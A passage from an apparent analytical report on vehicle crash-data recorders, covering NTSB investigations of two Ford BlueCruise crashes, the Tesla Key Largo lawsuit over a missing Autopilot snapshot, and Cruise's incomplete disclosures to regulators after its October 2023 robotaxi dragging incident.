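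The two-second pre-event window was also too short. Given the road's bend and slope, a driver could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, or about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed. The Genesis may have blocked that view until it swerved, which would have left the Ford's driver with much less time. Testers call it a *cut-out* when the car in front moves aside and reveals a stopped one. The board could not determine whether this was a cut-out, because the Genesis had already changed lanes when the recording began. A window of even five seconds might have shown whether it was.

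The board still concluded that an attentive driver at the 45 mph limit would have had time to react, because at that speed the clear view lasts almost 8 seconds. This driver was probably not attentive, since the board estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. However, the driver-monitoring module recorded her as looking at the windshield for the full five seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

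The photograph showed her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it. Investigators went to a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, and put a volunteer in the same position in another Mach-E, where they could watch the monitoring system's output live. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road.

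This shows only that she could have used a phone without setting off an alert. Her phone records contain no call or text at the time of the crash, and the board never got the phone itself. The board wrote "likely" in its finding on phone use, as it had for the Mountain View driver, but this time it had a picture as evidence.

### Enabled, requested and carried out

Ford let drivers of these cars switch off emergency braking after starting the car, and BlueCruise would still work without it. If the record had shown only that the car did not brake, investigators could not have told whether the driver had switched the system off, the system had never commanded braking, or the brakes had failed to respond to a command.

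In both crashes, the airbag module recorded in separate fields whether emergency braking was enabled and whether the car had requested it. Emergency braking was enabled but not requested, so the drivers had not switched the system off. The NTSB called the separate fields "particularly useful" for this reason. In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module also recorded whether the car had applied the brakes.

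But "not requested" does not explain why the system made no request. The board's explanation for San Antonio is that the system did not detect a hazard. In Philadelphia, the system detected a vehicle, gave it a confidence of 0 and also made no request. The San Antonio Ford may have detected the Honda and likewise given it a confidence of 0, or it may not have detected it at all. The BlueCruise module contained no data, so there is no way to tell which.

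The records of the collision warning were worse. In Philadelphia the system requested a warning within the last 0.2 seconds before impact. The module does not record whether the car carries out such a request, so investigators could not determine whether the driver received a chime or a message on the panel. This did not matter here, because no driver can react in 0.2 seconds. But if the request had come three seconds before impact, investigators could not have told whether the driver ignored the warning or never received it. They faced the same gap with Uber's requested slowdown in Tempe.

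In the San Antonio crash, the airbag and driver-monitoring modules both recorded that the car had not requested emergency braking, so this is known even though the BlueCruise module failed. Collision warnings, however, were recorded only by the BlueCruise module. The board nevertheless writes that the warning system began to engage only in Philadelphia. Its only evidence for San Antonio was the recollection of the driver, who had also forgotten two distraction alerts.

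Ford offers a version of cruise control that reads speed limits and holds the car to within a margin the driver sets, up to 20 mph over the limit. No module or telematics program recorded whether this feature was on or what limit the car had detected. In San Antonio the Ford was going about 5 mph over the limit, which would have been possible with the feature on or off.

In Philadelphia the board inferred that the feature was off, because 72 mph is more than 20 over the posted 45. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because the car's map still had the old limit of 55, which would have allowed 75. The camera's reading of a sign overrides the map, and the board assumed that the camera could read the work-zone signs, which were clearly visible. A single stored number would have made the inference unnecessary.

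### Lining up the clocks

The modules in the car measure time from their trigger, which the NTSB treats as the moment of the crash, while Telematic Two stamps each entry with a time of day. To combine the two timelines, investigators needed a recorder that had both kinds of time, and the driver-monitoring module did. In Philadelphia, it recorded the crash at 3:16:11 a.m., so an alert stamped 3:15:45 would have come 26 seconds before impact.

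The result depends on the two clocks agreeing, and the telematics entries are precise only to the second. The airbag module's data allow a rough check. The module recorded the Philadelphia crash in the 16th minute after the ignition came on, and the first telematics entry, made when the car was stationary, is from 15 minutes and 52 seconds before the crash.

If the driver-monitoring module had failed instead of the BlueCruise module, investigators would have had much more trouble working out when the alerts occurred. The Pennsylvania State Police report gives the time of the crash as 3:20, about four minutes later than the time in the Ford's data. An error of that size would make it impossible to match an alert with a driver's glance.

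### What the struck cars recorded

The struck vehicles may also have had recorders, but the 1999 Honda's airbag module was too old for investigators to download. They got some of the information they wanted from the car's light bulbs. The filament of a lit bulb is hot and stretches under a sudden impact. One filament in the left taillight had stretched, so either a brake light or a parking light was on. A witness who had narrowly avoided the Honda did not recall seeing any lights.

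The Elantra's module worked and held five seconds of data at two readings a second. The car was standing still with its engine idling. The module recorded a strong push forward and, a fraction of a second later, a sharp deceleration and the firing of the driver's airbag. Front airbags don't normally fire when a car is hit from behind, so this showed that the Elantra had been thrown into the Prius.

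It had also recorded that the driver's seat belt was latched. The driver was getting out of the car, and photographs indicate that the belt was buckled across an empty seat. The sensor reading was accurate, but anyone who took "latched" to mean "worn" would have wrongly concluded that the driver was in the seat.

The Prius's module held data from three other events but none from this crash, although it could detect impacts from behind and this one was hard enough to trigger a recording. The module works only when the ignition is on, so the board concluded that the car was probably switched off, which fits the police account that it had broken down. The missing record could serve as evidence that the car was off because investigators knew what the module needed in order to record. They had no such explanation for the empty BlueCruise module in San Antonio.

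### Ford's tools and Ford's reply

Police themselves read the airbag modules of both Fords. NHTSA, in its own defect investigation, also used the cars' event data recorders to establish that neither the drivers nor the automation had braked. Investigators depended on Ford to decrypt the data from the other two modules, but Ford did not learn of one crash until two weeks after it happened, or of the other until a month after. Ford also needed a special tool to read the driver-monitoring module, which had to come from the supplier that made the system.

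The NTSB wrote that without this help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. They would have had only the drivers' accounts. The San Antonio driver told police that BlueCruise was engaged, and the Philadelphia driver said her car was in "auto drive". Both were right, but the Philadelphia driver also wrongly put her speed at no more than 64 mph.

Investigators could check some of the data Ford decoded. The impact speed in the Philadelphia BlueCruise data was 72.3 mph, within 0.1 mph of the figure police had read from the airbag module. Investigators had no comparable record for checking the detections and confidence levels, just as they could not check Uber's classifications against Volvo's modules.

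Despite Ford's cooperation, the board could not get any data from the module behind the San Antonio car's center screen, which the driver had been looking at. Ford said that commercially available equipment could not read the module at the time. The board also did not get records for the driver's second phone, which used an internet calling service owned by Google. The board sent Google several subpoena requests but had received no data by the time it published.

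The board named driver distraction and overreliance on the automation in the probable cause of both crashes, and also named alcohol in the Philadelphia crash. It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring and to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, and asked NHTSA to require automation data to be recorded. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations, and had three pending investigations into BlueCruise, Shepardson reported. The criminal case against the Philadelphia driver had no trial date as of March 2026, according to Newsday.

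Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". It also said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", a statement reported by both KVIA and Noble, in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*. The statement is defensible with regard to the driving, because the board found no mechanical defects in either car and thought both crashes were probably beyond what the collision-avoidance systems could handle. It is harder to reconcile with the San Antonio crash, where a module whose functions included saving crash data saved none.

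According to Noble, Ford also said the board had not found that the functioning of emergency braking or the speed-limiting cruise control was a factor in either crash. The board's wording is less favorable. It listed the inability of the car's automation, including emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as one in Philadelphia. Ford pointed out that BlueCruise versions 1.4 and later work only with emergency braking enabled; the cars in the crashes had version 1.0. None of the replies Noble reported dealt with the recorders.

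## Court evidence: the missing Tesla data in the Key Largo case

A Tesla that crashed in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 saved a detailed record of the crash, unlike the BlueCruise module in the San Antonio Ford, which saved nothing about its crash. The car sent the record to Tesla within minutes, but the people suing the company obtained it only in late 2024. The NTSB did not investigate the Key Largo crash, according to a statement quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, so most of what the public knows about the data comes from the lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*.

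The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what both sides accepted about the crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot limited its speed there to 45 mph, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was going 62. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, and drove past a stop sign at a T-intersection and into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

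### Uploaded, confirmed, unlinked

After a crash, a Tesla's computer packs camera video and vehicle data into a single file, which the company calls a snapshot. According to Judge Beth Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the car normally compresses this file and sends it to Tesla over the air, and Tesla's system unpacks it and distributes the contents across its servers. The system indexes the contents by two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot control unit and one for the trip. Tesla can use this data to make an *augmented video* showing what the car's software was detecting and commanding.

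Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that the Key Largo car uploaded its snapshot automatically. Tesla's headquarters sent back an automated confirmation, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, as Teslas routinely did. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts, puts the upload about three minutes after the crash.

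Unlinking a file removes its entry from the directory that the storage system uses to locate files and marks its space as free. The contents stay there until the system writes something else over them, so someone who searches the storage directly can still find them.

The car's copy would therefore last only until something overwrote it, and switching on the control unit put it at risk. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that turning on the unit starts automatic processes, which can include software updates. Those processes could write to the storage that held the unlinked snapshot.

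### The visit to the service center

In May 2019, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. Riso testified that the lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to put in it. According to Electrek, Tesla then provided call logs and the owner's manual but not the snapshot, which had reached its servers a month earlier.

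In June, Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center: the media control unit behind the center screen, and the Autopilot control unit, which held the unlinked snapshot. A technician plugged the media unit into another Tesla, copied some data onto a thumb drive and told Riso the data was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never powered on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the visit, Thadani and Siddiqui report.

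Riso testified that he never let the parts out of his sight. That is good custody by the usual standard, but only the unit's own records could show whether the computer inside was writing to its storage.

### Five years later

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and augmented video in May 2023. Tesla said it found video from the forward camera and a diagnostic log, but found nothing in its index under either identifier for the snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. Tesla did not change its answer after court hearings in March and May 2024.

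A missing index entry is weak support for that conclusion, because the entry would also be missing if the snapshot had arrived and somebody had later removed the entry, or if the system had never indexed the snapshot properly.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, had spent years recovering data from Autopilot computers. He objected that Tesla's proposal was "exactly the advice" he would give if he wanted to destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms and inspected the computers together on October 30.

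The hacker worked from a bit-for-bit copy of the unit's storage chip. Unlike an ordinary copy of the files, this kind includes the space marked as free, and it lets an examiner work without changing the original. Within minutes, he found the snapshot data and Tesla's confirmation that it had received the file.

The confirmation was better evidence than a record that the car had sent the snapshot, because an upload can fail partway. Tesla's side sent the confirmation after the file arrived, so a confirmation on the car meant that Tesla had received the snapshot. The car kept the confirmation, so the plaintiffs could find it without searching Tesla's servers. Moore pointed out that the car had unlinked its copy of the snapshot after the confirmation came, so the deletion was also consistent with a completed upload.

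Electrek reports that the recovered data also included the file's name, its path on Tesla's server and its checksum (a short value computed from the file's contents). With these details, Tesla could look for that file directly instead of relying on its own index.

Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along. Accounts differ on whether the data was deleted from its servers. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the plaintiffs' experts had confirmed that the data was never deleted. Electrek likewise reports that Tesla eventually produced the untouched file, which it dates to May 2025, although Bloom's order of April 14 already records Tesla's admission.

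My guess is that somebody deleted one copy or its index entry while another copy survived, in which case these accounts could all be true. That would also explain why Tesla's search failed. Neither Bloom's order nor Thadani and Siddiqui's article identifies who deleted anything, when, or why, but a log of deletions could have shown this. A *preservation hold*, which suspends deletion once an incident is known, might have prevented the problem, and it might prevent the same problem with an AI agent's logs.

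### What the snapshot showed

The augmented video the plaintiffs made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away (roughly 1.9 seconds at 62 mph) and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away (roughly 1.3 seconds). The software was planning a path straight through the Tahoe. Both sides accepted that the car had also detected the stop sign and the edge of the road, that it gave no audible warning, and that it never braked. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert, but the car gave no reason for the shutoff.

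Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the video proved McGee had time to react if he had been watching. McGee's own testimony supports that claim far better than the detection distances do, since 1.9 seconds is not much time to react. He acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said the video showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Moore also testified that the car's map data marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", but Autopilot stayed on there. Separate log data that Tesla produced late included two minutes of radar readings. The plaintiffs contended that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have roughly doubled the time available for a warning. But a radar return does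 not mean that the software recognized an obstacle. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, Ford's system detected the stopped car but gave the detection a confidence of 0.

Tesla answered that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that its emergency braking was designed only for objects in the car's lane. The two readings of the video are compatible. McGee could have avoided the crash by looking up, and the car detected hazards without sounding a warning.

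### Concealment or clumsiness

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot from the start. They said that the company steered Riso away from asking for it, that someone tried to delete it from the servers, and that Tesla later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. One of their lawyers, Adam Boumel, said there was "too much going on here for it to be anything other than intentional".

Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper, and called the episode a "perfect storm". He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding data so helpful to its defense. This argument about motive is reasonable, but it is weakened by the fact that the same data also helped the plaintiffs. Schreiber claimed at trial that Tesla had used the snapshot in its analysis of the crash. If so, it is hard to see how the company could have believed that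 the car never sent it.

Bloom had ruled on the dispute three months before the trial. She did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and was not persuaded that it had deliberately tried to destroy any. But she found Tesla negligent in failing to locate and produce the data on time, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees, for obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the augmented video. Tesla overstated the ruling in its later motion, writing that the court had found "no coverup" when it had found that the plaintiffs had not proved one.

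### When electronic evidence goes missing

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. It applies when a party should have kept data for a lawsuit but lost it by not taking reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only the measures needed to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling the jury to presume that the data was unfavorable or deciding the whole case against that party. The federal court in the Key Largo case also considered this rule in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Amended Spoliation Motion on CCTV and VDR*, which declined to sanction a cruise line over overwritten security video and data from a ship's recorder.

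Bloom applied Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying court orders to hand over evidence. Her order does not mention Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic data and would have been a poor fit because the plaintiffs had recovered the snapshot. The plaintiffs wanted her to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat Autopilot as proven defective. She required bad faith and real damage to their case for penalties that severe, and they already had the data.

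Recovering the snapshot made a heavy penalty less likely, but rules against losing evidence are of little use to someone who can't prove that the evidence existed. Without the snapshot, the plaintiffs would have had no confirmation that Tesla ever received it, and Tesla's statement that the car had sent nothing might have stood.

In October 2025, a Florida state judge did find intent in a different fatal-crash case, ruling that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two 2023 orders (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). That dispute was about vehicle-testing documents. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that Tesla finally delivered them in a form the judge called "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

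### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the Key Largo crash and McGee 67%. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported.

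The missing data's influence on the jury is uncertain. According to Tesla, jurors heard three witnesses who testified only about the data before Bloom ruled that the handling of that data was irrelevant to punitive damages. She still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two outside specialists pointed instead to Autopilot's design and Tesla's marketing, though they had not yet read the transcripts.

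Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation asked the court to reverse the punitive damages award (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The same day, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to throw out the whole judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

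### What a lawsuit brings out

NTSB investigators relied on Tesla and Ford to decode much of the crash data. In the Key Largo case, Tesla said it didn't have a particular file. The plaintiffs had good reason to doubt this, and they recovered the file with their own forensic team. The lawsuit also made public how Tesla indexes crash data and required Tesla employees to testify under oath.

The case also brought out records from before the crash, which showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of owning the car. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. As in Mountain View, the final seconds of data would not have shown this history.

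But litigation is an unreliable source of such evidence. Each side looks for facts that help it win, so both may ignore questions that help neither. Litigation is also slow, and the verdict in this case came more than six years after the crash. Few of these cases get that far. Thadani and Siddiqui counted two earlier Tesla wins in court and at least four settlements before trial. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer in this case, and the plaintiffs said they had refused a confidential offer from Tesla. If either side had accepted, much of the snapshot's history would probably have stayed private.

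The victims here were also bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing, so a driver with the same evidence would have had much less reason to sue. Such evidence may also be harder to recover now. The hacker who recovered the snapshot said Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed the same way today.

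## A company review and a prosecution: the Cruise crash of October 2023

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise had the full video within five hours, whereas the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case spent years getting the crash data. By morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging. The company then briefed federal and state regulators without mentioning it and left it out of its first two written reports. The following year, Cruise admitted to filing a false report.

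Most of the public record comes from Cruise. In January 2024 the company published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators, with a technical appendix by the engineering consultants Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

### Why the car moved again

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The Nissan carried her forward and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove about another 20 feet with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

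Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the Cruise car's video and sensor data, counting from the moment the car touched her:

| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian; Cruise car is going 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | Software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | Software starts commanding braking and a slight turn to the right |
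| 0 | Contact, at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | Car starts moving again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | Car comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian either. The timings support this, because to avoid contact the car would have had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in the lane. It commanded braking half a second later. Exponent did not work out how much less severe the impact would have been if the car had commanded braking as soon as she landed.

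The second movement is harder to excuse. After a collision, Cruise's software chose its response partly based on which side of the car was hit, which it determined from where it had been tracking the object just before impact. The pedestrian was lying so low that the relevant lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

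The car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position and drove on. It stopped 20 feet later only because the left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Cruise cars could travel up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over. The software briefly detected the woman's legs while she was under the car, but it never classified or tracked them.

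Changes of classification, which were central to the failure in Tempe, also happened in the Cruise crash. Exponent could rule them out as a cause of the second movement because the collision software treats everything that isn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. Exponent needed Cruise's design documents as well as the logs to establish this. An investigator who knew only that the classifications had changed might have blamed the changes again.

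Exponent inspected the car and reviewed its data frame by frame, but it depended on Cruise for the data and said it could not guarantee the material was complete. Outsiders can check even less, because Cruise blacked out much of the appendix. Smith complained in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the redactions covered even the number of exterior camera views.

### A review commissioned by the company

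Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel on October 25, 2023, the day after the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The firm represented both Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They examined what Cruise had told officials and left the safety of its cars for others to assess.

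This design works well for establishing who at Cruise knew what, and when. Much of the best evidence is messages on Slack, the company's chat system, timestamped to the minute. Employees wrote most of them before there was any review to prepare for. Cruise also waived legal privilege over a month of its in-house lawyers' communications about the crash, which outside investigators would not normally see. Quinn Emanuel also criticized its client, blaming poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

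The review is much weaker on what the regulators saw and understood, because the lawyers did not interview any regulators and relied mainly on Cruise employees' recollections and on documents from the time.

The review also lacked interviews with some of the best witnesses inside Cruise. The company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December, while the review was under way, and four contractors who had been at the scene and two remote assistance operators never gave interviews. According to notes from Cruise's earlier inquiry, one of the operators had seen the pedestrian hit the car and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential. That may be right about the briefings, but these people could have helped establish when anyone working for Cruise first knew of the dragging. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), an analysis based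 on the published report, concludes that the remote assistance team seemed to know almost immediately, while the crisis team had to work it out early the next morning.

Smith also noticed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, even though Cruise finally disclosed the dragging in writing at GM's urging.

### Six versions of one video

Within nine hours of the crash, Cruise had six videos of it:

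| Length | Available | Made by | Left out | Seen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 9:29 p.m. | The car, automatically | Everything before the collision | Remote assistance |
| 14 s | 9:32 p.m. | The car, automatically | The pullover and dragging | Cruise staff, police |
| 21 s | 10:04 p.m. | Cruise, by slowing down the 14-second video | Everything from the Cruise car's impact onward | Reporters, by screen share |
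| 4 s | 1:06 a.m. | Kyle Vogt, the chief executive | The Cruise car | Senior staff |
| 45 s | 2:14 a.m. | The car's data, processed at a Cruise facility | Sound | City officials; federal and state regulators, in disputed circumstances |
| 12 s | 3:21 a.m. | Matt Wood, director of systems integrity | Everything from the Cruise car's impact onward | Cruise staff; linked in the agenda for the DMV briefing |

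The three-second clip was low-resolution, but it had sound, which the 14-second and 45-second videos lacked. It covered the moments right after the collision, so based on Exponent's timings it probably included the start of the second movement.

Cruise executives wanted the shorter edits to correct early news reports, which blamed Cruise for the crash and didn't mention the Nissan. A government affairs executive asked Wood to include the Nissan's impact and "the person landing in front of us and then cut it there". Interviewees said Vogt also wanted to avoid showing the woman's injuries. Cruise staff did not yet have the full video, and two of them argued for showing regulators the 14-second version, the most complete one they had.

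Cruise staff could have had the full video sooner. The company's system prioritized collision footage and finished processing the 45-second video at 2:14 a.m., but it didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed everything else from the car. Wood made his 12-second cut from the older footage more than an hour after the full video was ready. At 3:45 a.m. he worked out from remote assistance data that the car had driven on with the woman underneath, and he posted this in a Slack channel with 77 people. By then, the full video, which would have confirmed this, had been ready for an hour and a half.

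The late notification delayed Cruise by four hours, but it does not explain how the company then treated the press. Staff discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45, well before the briefings. The leaders decided not to correct the company's public statement. Cruise's press staff kept showing reporters the 21-second video well into the afternoon and telling them that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact. Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, citing a local politician. Smith considers this treatment of the press the clearest wrong in the affair and says that it became intentional at some point.

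### What the regulators saw

Cruise employees used a list of likely questions to prepare for their October 3 briefing of NHTSA. According to notes from the preparatory meeting, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team still planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

The video kept freezing or blacking out because Wood was playing it over a poor home internet connection. At least two participants recalled that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed. Nobody from Cruise described the part that NHTSA had missed. When an official asked whether the sensors could detect that a pedestrian was trapped, Wood said yes. This was true at best in a narrow sense, because the software had detected the pedestrian's legs only briefly. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at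 1:40 that afternoon.

Accounts still conflict over what video the DMV saw an hour after the NHTSA meeting. All but one of the Cruise participants told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full video, again with glitches. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's security analysts examined Wood's computer and found that he had the 45-second file and other versions, and that he had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes. They could not tell which version he had played, or how much of it.

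Wood pointed out that the full video was the only file in his media player's history. But he couldn't remember whether he had played the video in that program or in a web browser, and the player's history would not include anything played in a browser.

Ten days later, Cruise showed the DMV a new nine-minute video from six cameras. It left out the lower front views that showed the impact and pullover most clearly. An official objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for the "9 camera view". The objection is consistent with Cruise's account that the DMV had seen the full video on October 3, but doesn't prove it, because the 12-second and 14-second versions also showed nine cameras.

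Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had most likely played the full video, but called the question of which version it played "beside the point", since Cruise should have described the dragging in any case. That is true of Cruise's duty to disclose, but the question matters more for judging its intentions. Playing a version that stopped before the impact would look much worse than playing the full video over a bad connection.

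The strongest evidence that the full video was clear enough comes from a third briefing that afternoon, for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. This time the video played properly. The officials had Wood replay it up to half a dozen times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it was. The DMV later said it had learned of the second movement from another government agency.

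The records are also incomplete on what Cruise's staff had seen. A contractor at the scene had taken more than 100 photos and videos, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path. These files were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m., and from 5:11 a.m. onward more than 100 employees opened the database. The database recorded who had opened it but not which files they looked at.

Several people who briefed officials said they had not known about the dragging. Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, said he was still unaware of it when he left the DMV meeting. A record of opened files might have supported or contradicted these statements. Without one, investigators had to rely on messages, attendance lists and memory.

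### Three reports to NHTSA

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, Cruise also had to describe the crash in writing, including "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". It gave most of this work to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he drafted the first report on October 3. He sent the draft for approval to two lawyers, Fenrick and Andrew Rubenstein, and a communications director. Both lawyers knew about the second movement. After the NHTSA briefing that morning, Rubenstein had written to a colleague that the video cut out "before the vehicle started moving again".

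The reviewers made changes, such as replacing "launching the pedestrian" with "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about two hours after engineers had shown senior leaders a chart of the car's movements.

For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues on Slack for any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no." The colleague later said he had meant only her condition, but the paralegal understood him to mean that there were no updates at all. The paralegal also found no updates in the incident database. The report therefore stated that nothing had changed, although Forbes had reported the dragging several days earlier. Cruise's rules required a supervisor's approval only if the paralegal decided that an update was needed, so nobody reviewed his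 decision that no update was needed.

In November, GM and Bleich pressed for a fuller third report. Rubenstein thought the report could omit the dragging because an upcoming recall notice would cover it. Cruise included the dragging anyway, writing that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

By then NHTSA had opened a defect investigation, and Cruise had told the agency about the recall of 950 driving systems. The company said a software update would have kept the car stationary after the collision.

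NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise over the first two reports. It notes that the agency already had the video when the first report arrived, so handing over the footage did not excuse Cruise from describing what it showed. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries, which suggests that its incomplete reporting went beyond the October crash. The order requires Cruise to report regularly on the miles its cars drive, the kind of usage data the NTSB had wanted from manufacturers after Williston.

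### A false report and the question of intent

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise employees had set out to mislead regulators. Its main argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video and played it for city officials on the same day, which would make little sense if it had planned to hide the dragging. The lawyers also reported contrary evidence from one interviewee, who recalled hearing that a participant in the DMV meeting had said "we dodged a bullet" because the officials had not noticed the dragging. They reasoned that relief after the meeting did not prove that anyone had intended to deceive the officials.

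Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company agreed to a $500,000 fine and a safety compliance program. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can resume it if Cruise breaks the agreement.

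The review and the admission partly concern different acts, since Quinn Emanuel's evidence of good faith is mostly about the video and the criminal charge concerns a written record. When Cruise released the review, it summarized the finding on intent as applying to the "oral briefings on October 3", though the report's wording was broader. Quinn Emanuel had also called its findings provisional because its lawyers were still reading documents.

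The admission is also limited as evidence because Cruise made it in a settlement, so no court tested the evidence of intent. The U.S. Attorney's Office gave Cruise credit for making the internal investigation public and for providing privileged documents and witnesses. It also noted, without naming them, that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. The paralegal who filed the first report said he hadn't known about the dragging, and the lawyers who had known did not discuss including it. The public record does not establish who, if anyone, decided to leave the dragging out of the report.

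## What vehicles must record by law

Ford, Tesla, Uber and Cruise chose to record what their driving software was doing. US law did not require it then and still doesn't. European and Chinese rules require more, but the most detailed ones apply only at Level 3 and above, so they don't cover BlueCruise or Autopilot.
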